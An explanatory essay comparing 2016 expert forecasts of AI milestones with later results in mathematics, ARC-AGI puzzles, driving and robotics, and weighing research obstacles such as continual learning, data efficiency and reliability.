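| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Met by 2023 | OpenAI |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than human drivers | 2027 | Open | Aurora |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met in December 2025 | Axiom; Kung and colleagues |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose them | 2059 | Unclear | Howlett |

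The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these programs looked for copied text, and a language model's original sentences would usually get past them. Some schools now use software that tries to recognise AI writing, which the respondents probably did not have in mind. As for the grade, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records the top mark for the model on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays.

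The translation milestone requires only the skill of a bilingual amateur, but across most kinds of text and most popular languages. Language models did very well in the 2024 WMT translation contest, although its organisers titled their report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. Models can translate better than a bilingual amateur before machine translation is solved, so the title doesn't rule out that they have met the milestone.

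Whether a milestone counts as met can depend on its wording. DeepMind announced in 2020 that its Agent57 system beat the human baseline on 57 Atari games, but the milestone was "all Atari games", and there are hundreds. Grace found that researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 games that met some basic conditions, so success on them probably carries over to the rest. She concluded that the milestone was more likely than not feasible, about five years before its forecast date.

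Poker is harder to settle. In 2019 an AI system beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em, including a former World Series of Poker champion. Commenters on Grace's post pointed out that the World Series mostly uses tables of nine or ten players, and that the programs do not adjust their play to exploit weak opponents, as a professional would. Luck also matters so much in a single tournament that "well enough to win" has no precise meaning.

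DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human StarCraft players in 2019. That rank falls short of beating the best players half the time, and the program received data from the game instead of watching the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other work, so nobody knows whether another year of effort would have been enough.

Survey respondents in Grace (2017) rated Angry Birds the easiest of all 32 tasks, with a 90% chance of success within six or ten years, depending on how the question was framed. AI had not succeeded by 2020, and the website of the academic contest for Angry Birds programs was citing the survey to press entrants to do better. The delay may reflect large laboratories' lack of interest more than the difficulty of the task.

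Handling objects has gone worse than expected despite heavy spending by companies, which suggests more clearly that the task itself is hard. In 2025 Dyna Robotics showed a robot folding napkins for 24 hours with few failures, but it worked at about 60% of human speed, and napkins are much simpler to fold than shirts. The same year, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot that company staff could operate remotely for chores it had not learned. A robot that relies on such help does not meet the survey's standard of "unaided machines".

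### The mathematics milestones

The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems worth ten points each. In 2025 the best entrant scored 110 and the median score was 2.

Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began, on 6 December 2025. Its system solved eight of the twelve within the exam time and the other four later. Eight full solutions are worth 80 points, fewer than the best human's 110, so the system would not have won under exam conditions. The milestone has no time limit, though. The system wrote all twelve proofs in Lean, so anyone can check them by computer.

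Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved ten of the twelve problems in Rocq, another proof-checking language. The model's training data ended in May 2025, seven months before the contest.

The tests by Kung and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, show how a language model gets this far. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write a complete Lean proof in one go, it solved none of the twelve problems, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers then put the same model inside a system that works in steps:

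1. It tries to prove the theorem directly, using error messages from Lean to revise the proof.
2. If that fails, it drafts a plan in ordinary language and breaks the theorem into smaller claims.
3. Lean checks that the theorem would follow if the smaller claims were true.
4. The model reviews whether the smaller claims are really easier, and drops the plan if they are not.
5. The system treats each claim as a new theorem and starts again, keeping everything it has proved for reuse.

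With this system, the model solved all twelve. The obstacle had been writing a long, fully correct argument in one attempt. The researchers overcame it by adding planning, memory and a strict checker, without retraining the model for proofs.

Research mathematics was the survey's harder milestone, and the evidence on it is mixed. In June 2026 Howlett reported that the best AI model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second round of the First Proof test. Kung and colleagues' system solved nine problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another AI system had already solved those nine, but Kung and colleagues' system did not see the earlier proofs. People chose the questions in both cases. Axiom itself says that research differs from competitions because mathematicians must also introduce definitions and decide how to look at a problem.

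Top journals have not had time to judge the hundreds of AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, but the dispute is about whether AI has reached the milestone 33 years early.

### Symbols early, objects late

AI reached the Putnam math competition milestone about 24 years earlier than researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected, while robots missed the forecast dates for laundry and LEGO. The researchers had expected robots to handle laundry 28 years before AI won the Putnam. Hans Moravec had warned in the 1980s that it would be easier to give a computer adult performance on intelligence tests than the perception and movement of a one-year-old, but the respondents predicted the opposite order.

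StarCraft and Angry Birds are exceptions to this pattern. Both are played entirely on a screen, and a computer can score them automatically and let a program practise any number of times. Those advantages helped in mathematics and Atari, but AI has had no clear success in StarCraft or Angry Birds. The laboratories' choice of problems must explain part of the record.

Averaging the misses in the table would make the experts look far too pessimistic, partly because a milestone forecast for 2050 can arrive decades early, while one forecast for 2022 cannot yet be more than four years late. Some of that apparent pessimism would disappear if laundry folding took until 2040.

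Late milestones matter more for HLMI than early ones, because HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task. If machines can do mathematics in 2025 instead of 2050 but still can't do a plumber's job, HLMI is no closer, unless the mathematics helps someone build a machine that can do that job.

### Puzzles built to resist language models

In 2019, François Chollet designed a test for the ability he thought AI lacked. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new.

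His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so stored answers should not help. If language models mainly recombine what they have seen, they should do badly on these puzzles however large they become.

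AI systems did poorly on François Chollet's ARC-AGI test for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, a far larger effort released in 2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with much more computing. OpenAI had trained o3 with the same method as o1. Chollet called the result a real advance but did not consider o3 to be AGI.

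Critics were therefore right that making the same kind of model larger would not be enough, but any who expected a long wait as a result were wrong, because the new training method arrived within about five years of the test.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025 with puzzles that often combine several rules. A leading model scored 3% in May 2025, and by July 2026 the best score was over 90%.

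ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with simple video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best AI score at release was 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

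The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes a model each screen and stores its past moves. The foundation uses this harness for every company's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. The higher score is also relevant to HLMI, because the surveys' definition covers machines, and a harness is part of the machine.

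Something similar happened with mathematics benchmarks. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, though on a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath.

### Driving, the obstacle that lasted

Driverless cars looked close much earlier. In 2007, several completed a mock city course in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis for the following year.

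Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. For years afterwards, companies still ran into situations nobody had planned for. In San Francisco, people disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a Cruise car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. Cruise lost its Californian permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service.

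A hypothetical example shows why rare events cause such long delays. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each occurs on average once in ten million miles. A company that tests its cars for a million miles has a 9.5% chance (1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup>) of meeting any given kind, so it will meet about 95 of them. The other 905 together occur about once every 11,000 miles, or roughly once a year for a typical American driver. After ten million miles of testing, about 368 kinds are still unknown. It takes fifty million miles to reduce that number to about seven.

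The early results in this example are accurate but misleading. The car handles nearly every mile well, but engineers can't tell how many problems they haven't yet encountered.

By February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Its cars drive themselves but can send remote staff requests for advice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many stopped at dark traffic lights while their requests for confirmation piled up. Tesla's service began in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car.

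Trucks are further behind. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but put a person back in the cab within weeks at the truck manufacturer's request. The milestone also requires automating the whole occupation at lower cost, including driving in bad weather and dealing with loading docks and breakdowns. That seems unlikely by 2027.

Respondents to the 2016 survey seem to have allowed for much of the difficulty of driving that companies ignored, so driving should not count as a failure of the survey. Their date for self-driving trucks was seven years later than Musk's for robotaxis, and the respondents who had studied in Europe put it at 2029.

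Self-driving cars also complicate the research bottleneck argument, because no single missing discovery accounts for their delay. Much of the work was what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, which here meant driving more miles, improving sensors, making detailed maps and fixing one failure after another. Their distinction between grind and insight suggests that people can estimate grind fairly well, but the companies estimated it badly because they could not see how much there was. A critic can therefore correctly predict a long delay but give the wrong reason for it.

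### What passing a benchmark shows

Optimists can read this history as evidence that the obstacles were illusory. They argue that if mathematical insight or the ability to handle new puzzles had been a real barrier, systems built on language models would have stalled there. Sceptics answer that the systems passed the tests without gaining the abilities the tests were meant to measure, as chess programs once did by searching through moves.

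New problems are a good test of whether a system relies on remembered answers, since such a system should fail on them. The results, including those on the Putnam problems, favour the optimists. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu claimed perfect scores at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam, and Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help. Two years earlier, Google's best system had solved four of the six problems and needed two to three days.

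Models that do well on one kind of problem can still fail on a new kind. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but its preview version scored only 0.37% on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3. If the puzzles had measured a general ability to learn new things, a near-perfect score should have carried over at least partly to the games. This is the best evidence for the sceptics, although the games also require memory over many moves, which the puzzles do not. The sceptics also have to explain why scores on the games rose above 60% within six months.

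Axiom's proofs include examples of both insight and brute force. One problem asked for the smallest matrices that could satisfy a long list of conditions. Axiom's mathematicians had found only partial constructions when the system suggested turning each matrix into a direction in space, a step most mathematicians would call insight. This reduced the problem to arranging 2,025 arrows. On another problem, one of the mathematicians found an argument that fits in a single picture, while the system wrote 1,061 lines that check case after case. The system also took five hours and a great deal of computing to solve a problem that had defeated nearly everyone in the office.

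Benchmarks can also understate what models can do. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, rose less than forecasters had expected in 2025, and Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the reason. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a flawless programmer might have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

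A fair and uncontaminated test can still leave out most of a job. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, gives quick feedback and rarely requires doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but become useful only as fast as sceptics predict. AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, which is evidence against his claim about usefulness.

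Neither reading fits all the cases. Driving and laundry were real obstacles, and so were the ARC puzzles until researchers found a new training method. In mathematics, AI systems got past the obstacle partly by using a method that people don't use. This matters for HLMI only where the method depends on something the job lacks, such as a perfect checker or the chance to try millions of times.

Unlike a Putnam score, the Go milestone directly tests whether a machine can learn a difficult skill from a human amount of practice, because it allows only as many training games as a human champion has played. Respondents in 2016 gave it an even chance of being met by 2034.

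## The research problems said to stand in the way today

In 2025, Yarrow Bouchard published a list of six unsolved research problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency (learning a skill from a human amount of practice), generalization and reliability. Bouchard, who also criticised the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires solving all six, that larger models will not solve them, and that language models have made no progress on any of them.

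Bouchard uses "AGI" to mean a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as a human does, and needs no more examples than a human to do so. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is defined by performance and cost, so a problem on the list delays it only if some job depends on solving that problem.

Bouchard distrusts extrapolating from rising test scores to conclude that AGI is near, or from slow progress on the six problems to conclude that it is centuries away, because neither trend comes with an explanation of what drives it. Bouchard thinks it is hopeless to guess whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away, since nobody can predict how basic science will go. Yet Bouchard also makes a confident forecast, putting the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%.

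The six problems also overlap. A system that generalized well would need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so one advance might deal with three of them.

### Planning, video and generalization

Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into smaller goals, and those into smaller ones still. To make a sandwich, a person has to get bread, which involves walking to the kitchen, which may involve stepping around a chair. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models that reason at length before answering failed at planning in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models solved the small towers but failed on the large ones, even when the researchers gave them the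 procedure for solving the puzzle.

Critics of the experiment replied that the longest answers required more text than the models could write, and that the same models could write a short program to solve a tower of any height. Planning has also improved since then. The theorem-proving system that Kung and colleagues tested divides a theorem into smaller claims and then divides those, which fits Bouchard's description of hierarchical planning. Because people designed that procedure and a proof checker caught every mistake, the result is weak evidence that AI can plan a marketing campaign, but it does make the claim of "no progress" hard to defend.

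Video is harder to learn from than text because it has no equivalent of words. A language model can give each likely next word a probability. A camera approaching a red traffic light could record countless slightly different next frames. A model that tries to predict every pixel uses most of its capacity on details like moving leaves.

Yann LeCun's case against language models rests largely on this problem. He argues that intelligent behaviour requires a world model, a system that predicts the results of an action, and that such a model cannot be learned from text alone. His proposed design turns each video frame into a short summary that omits details such as the leaves. It then predicts the next summary from the current one and a possible action, and chooses the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

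Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested the idea in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms using it in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive after so little robot data, but a failure rate of 20% to 35% is too high for warehouse work.

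LeCun's argument matters for HLMI because HLMI includes physical work. It also fits the record of the 2016 milestones, in which AI mastered competition mathematics early but was late to master laundry. His argument has been less accurate about what models can learn from text. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly larger language model would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly saying that the object would move.

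Generalization means coping with situations the training data did not cover. Bouchard's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th without more training. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers this the most basic problem. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

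Sutskever concluded that AI is returning to an age of research. In his account, new ideas drove the field from 2012 to 2020, and companies then mostly scaled up a single method until 2025. With training text running short, he does not expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform what models can do. The jump on the ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026 shows that models can get much better at unfamiliar problems within months, which is evidence against a long halt. It doesn't refute Sutskever, because outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from scale and how much from new ideas.

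### Continual learning

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In training, a program shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the company stops training, tests the model and gives every user the same fixed copy. Anything a user then tells the model goes into its context, the text it processes when it answers. This doesn't change the weights, so the information isn't available in later sessions unless someone saved it.

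In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that companies had not replaced more of their staff with AI because language models don't learn on the job as people do. He said human employees are valuable largely because they build up context, notice their own failures and improve over months. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, but nobody can learn to play from instructions alone.

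That October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software, made the related point that language models have no equivalent of sleep, when the human brain seems to work through what has built up in a kind of temporary memory during the day and keep what matters.

New training tends to destroy old knowledge, which makes it hard to remedy this by training the model further after release. The same weights store many things, so adjusting them for a new task may damage unrelated knowledge, and the new examples don't reveal the damage. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes the difficulty as balancing plasticity, the flexibility to learn new tasks, with stability, the preservation of existing knowledge.

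In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. When they retrained all its weights, its score fell by 89%. When they used a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71%. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned as many new facts, and its general-knowledge score fell by 11%.

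That looks promising, but a broader test shows that a method's success depends heavily on what the model has to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two leave the weights unchanged and improve written instructions, one by rewriting the prompt and the other by maintaining a playbook of advice. Four retrain the weights, either on worked examples or by rewarding good attempts. Of the other two, one compresses material into a small add-on and the other temporarily changes the weights for each input.

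The researchers trained the model in stages and, after each one, tested it on every stage. They measured forgetting as the average of *R*<sub>*K*,*k*</sub> − *R*<sub>*k*,*k*</sub> over all stages but the last, where *R*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> is the model's accuracy on stage *k* after it has trained on stage *i*, and *K* is the final stage. A stage on which the model scored 70% just after learning it and 55% at the end would contribute −15 points to the average.

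| What changed between stages | What worked best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from using software tools to finance to biology | Self-distillation, which retrains the model while holding it close to its earlier answers | Prompt rewriting gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Individual facts, taken from monthly copies of Wikipedia | One form of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed, from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
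| A faint trend: whether a company's shares rise after its annual report | Self-distillation, which reached about 62% on future years | Prompt rewriting and reinforcement learning did worse on future years |
| The state of an email program after the AI system's own earlier actions | Both methods tested, a playbook and retraining on worked examples | Success came close to zero on chains of ten steps |

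Keeping a model close to its earlier answers preserved old skills best, but it was among the worst methods when facts changed. It slows the correction of outdated facts, a failure the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing", and in this test it also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Rewriting the prompt took in new facts fastest, but the optimizer was given only the facts that had changed, so nothing stopped it from making the model worse at the others.

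The email test is the most like real work. In a typical chain, the system must create a label, rename it and apply the renamed label to a particular message. With a playbook, the success rate of a model four times the size of Qwen3-8B rose from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. Qwen3-8B completed no chain longer than one step until the researchers trained it on a stronger system's successful attempts. It then completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

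These are small models that answered without extended reasoning, and larger ones may behave differently, according to the study. The strongest systems already work for many hours on software projects by keeping notes and summarising their own progress. Forgetting also has several sources. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a review of research since 2020, treats adding general knowledge, teaching a task and adjusting a model to people's preferences as separate stages, each with its own difficulties. A company that updated a model every night would have to monitor all three stages for problems.

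Long contexts partly substitute for learning. A context of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) holds roughly 750,000 English words. A worker who reads, hears and writes 10,000 words each working day would fill it in 75 working days. After that, the system has to summarise or look things up, and how well it remembers depends on what it saved. Companies also release new versions trained on newer data, so models do keep learning, though slowly and in the same way for every user.

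Whether this delays HLMI depends on how much job knowledge people can put into words. A lawyer who takes over a colleague's case can usually manage from the file, but someone who takes over from a violin maker with forty years' experience would learn much less from the maker's notes.

### Data efficiency

A child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a similar amount of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual rate for English of about 0.75 words per token, that is some 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times as many as the child.

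LeCun instead counts visual data. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about ten bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, about fifty times the text used to train a large language model at the time. This estimate supports his case for learning from video. But children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason, so visual data cannot be the main reason that people need so few words.

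AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, studied 971,000 games between human players before it began practising against itself. At ten minutes a game, that is 18.5 years of continuous play, far more than any beginner watches. Karpathy has explained that learning by trial and error is so wasteful for machines because a program may take thousands of actions and then receive a single number for whether it succeeded. Training then reinforces every action in a successful attempt, including the mistakes, whereas a person would think back over which moves had helped.

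This waste can be avoided. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games from two hours of play each, about what the human testers had been given, and beat them on the typical game. It learned a model of each game and practised inside it, using extra computing to make up for having less data.

Researchers have made similar gains with text. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They trained models on the same text many times, limited memorisation and combined several models. Their best method needed 5.17 times less data than a standard one, which is a large gain for one paper but tiny compared with the factor of 270,000.

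Models look much better when they learn from their context after training. A user can invent a word, define it once and have a model use it correctly in the next sentence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that when ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games without instructions, the model used fewer actions than the median human in the comparison. If that holds across most of the games, a model can now work out a small, unfamiliar world from as little experience as a person needs. The games are simple, however. The model also loses what it learned once the context is gone, so the data efficiency problem partly becomes a continual learning problem.

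Perhaps it is fairest to compare a model's training to human evolution and childhood combined, and its learning from context to an adult's first week in a job. Wasteful training also matters less when a company pays for it once and uses the resulting model millions of times.

Inefficient training becomes an obstacle where nobody can get more data. Epoch AI has estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3's training set equals 12% of that, so doubling it three times would use nearly all of the text. Companies can produce new training problems in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. They cannot do the same for rare diseases, or for decisions such as whether to merge two firms, where the outcome takes years to appear and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

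### Reliability

The length of the tasks an AI model can complete depends on how reliable it has to be. For an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two working days. METR estimated its 80% time horizon at only 3.1 hours.

AI systems have more chances to make mistakes on longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that they fail somewhat as radioactive atoms decay, with a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each hour. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>, where *h* is the 50% time horizon. With a 16-hour horizon, the chance of a fatal mistake is about 4.2% an hour. METR fits a different curve, which for these two figures is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>0.845</sup>).

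| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

METR has not measured the 99% figures, and the two curves give values for them that differ by a factor of more than three. On both curves, task length falls steeply as the required success rate rises. The model did worse at 80% than a constant failure rate predicts, which suggests that it failed some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

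The trend is nevertheless upward. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The increase to 3.1 hours in a little over a year is about twelvefold, or a doubling roughly every four months. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is approximate, but no plausible correction would eliminate the increase. Reliability is the problem on Bouchard's list with the clearest measured progress.

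Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that they will never be reliable enough on their own. They produce likely text but have no separate store of facts to check it against, so they state falsehoods as fluently as truths. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning worked best when the stakes were low and rough results were enough. He recommends neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, databases and programs.

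The mathematical systems of 2025 and 2026 partly follow Marcus's recipe, since a language model proposes steps and a program with strict rules checks them. He can fairly cite them as support for his view of language models, but they are weaker evidence for a late date, because engineers added the missing component within a few years of his complaint, using existing checkers.

Sutskever also named unreliability as a danger. In 2023 he told Patel that if language models disappointed economically, which he did not expect, the likely reason would be that users still had to check everything. In Karpathy's experience at Tesla, each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. He and his colleagues gained two or three nines in roughly five years there.

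How easily engineers can fix a model's unreliability depends on how its failures are spread across tasks, which a single success rate doesn't show. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks of a certain kind. If it has an 80% chance on every task, three independent attempts and a perfect checker reduce failures from 20% to 0.8%. If it always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, more attempts don't help.

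Checking also helps within a task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without error only 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes nine in ten mistakes as it goes, each step becomes 99.9% reliable and the success rate rises to 90%. This works when mistakes are visible, as when a program crashes, but no error message alerts the model when it misjudges the tone of a letter to a grieving customer.

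An unreliable machine can still be worth paying for. Suppose a person charges $100 for a report, a model can produce one for $1, and checking the model's version takes $30 of an expert's time. If one report in five has to be redone by hand, that adds an average of $20 per report, for a total of $51. The customer saves almost half, which helps explain how AI companies' revenue could grow so fast while models remained unreliable. But a person is still doing part of the work, so this falls short of HLMI.

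### How many researchers think a breakthrough is necessary

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey received 475 responses and accompanied the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub (2025).

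The panel's list of gaps resembles Bouchard's. The Decoder reports that the list included long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past episodes, reasoning about causes and interaction with the physical world. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, said in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks". This criticism has become dated faster than the others, given what models have since done in mathematics.

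The question behind the 76% figure did not ask when AGI would arrive, though critics often quote it as if three quarters of AI researchers thought AGI was far away. The question also did not define a current approach. Many respondents answered when models trained to reason at length were only months old, and someone who regards that training as a new approach could agree with the majority and still expect AGI soon. The respondents were also concentrated in universities (67%) and North America (53%).

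Around the same time, Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw company leaders' claims of imminent AGI as marketing. Yet in another survey of researchers, covered by Tech Brew (2025), 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That survey did not include a question about dates either. The two surveys had different respondents, but the majority views are compatible, since one can believe both that AGI will come and that it will take more than larger versions of today's models.

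The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is the only one of the three in which the same people answered questions about both breakthroughs and timing. Of its 103 respondents, 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and at least 19 of that group must also have said AGI already exists or is at most five years away.

The 19 people who must have given both answers could all be among the about 23 who, according to Playtech's figures, said that AGI already exists. They may have meant that the breakthrough had already happened, or they may have answered carelessly. If all 19 were in that group, everyone who expected AGI within the next five years could have thought present methods might be enough. That split is unlikely, but only the individual answers could rule it out, and neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives them.

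The sample is also small. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the 52.4% would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half. It is also unclear what respondents who said that AGI exists understood the term to mean. A month earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said he thought so too. AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

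Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence. Alliancy reports that 69.6% thought it would take a breakthrough, and Playtech reports that only 5.9% thought it already existed. Only 3.9% said that nobody will ever achieve AGI, though about half thought an essential idea was missing.

### Money, substitutes and a changing list

Defenders of early dates reply that an obstacle attracts money and talent once people recognize it. Investors had put $3 billion into Safe Superintelligence by April 2025, before it had any product, and LeCun left Meta that year to build world models at his own company. The rapid gains on the ARC puzzles also followed years of prizes and publicity.

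But funding has a mixed record. Companies spent heavily on driverless cars and household robots and missed their target dates by years. Funding seems to bring progress fastest where researchers can test an idea in an afternoon and get a trustworthy score, and continual learning is only starting to meet that condition. McCloskey and Cohen described forgetting 37 years ago, but for most of that time researchers could simply retrain their small networks from scratch. Commercial pressure to solve the problem began when models became too expensive to retrain every week.

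Another reply is that machines need not solve these problems at all. Readers who disagreed with Bouchard argued that an AI system can be worse than a person at learning and still do the person's job, because it works perhaps a hundred times faster, costs a thousandth as much and can read everything ever published in a field. One of them compared this to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. Such a system could, for example, go through every clinical trial and rank the treatments for each disease without needing insight.

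Bouchard answered that new situations arise constantly in ordinary work, and that a system which cannot grasp a new idea from a few examples cannot be a scientist or a journalist. As evidence, Bouchard cites driving, which is routine and repetitive, yet companies still restrict their cars to mapped areas and keep staff on call. This was a strong point in 2025, but it has become weaker as driverless services have spread even though the problem of data efficiency remains unsolved.

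The experiments on continual learning suggest that written notes can only partly replace learning. Notes helped the email system on chains of every length, but they helped least on the longest ones, where the system most needed its experience. If larger models show the same pattern, notes will be enough for tasks that take days or weeks, but not for jobs that people take years to master. Nobody has published a test that ran for years.

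Optimists also complain that the list of unsolved problems keeps changing. In 1961 Claude Shannon named pattern recognition as something computers were unusually bad at. After computers learned to recognise faces and speech, critics turned to reasoning, and then to learning on the job. Second Thoughts argues that critics who name a new weakness can be pointing out a real one, not inventing it to save face, and gives the example of an imaginary robot athlete. The robot wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, but when someone enters it for tennis, it cannot anticipate an opponent.

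Both descriptions can be true of different critics, depending on whether a critic says in advance what would count as success. François Chollet did so with his puzzles, and he acknowledged the advance when a model solved them. Bouchard declines to, arguing that measuring a poorly understood thing too early produces misleading numbers, and prefers to judge progress by reading the research. The worry is reasonable after so many flawed benchmarks, but under this approach two people can read the same papers and disagree about whether there has been any progress.

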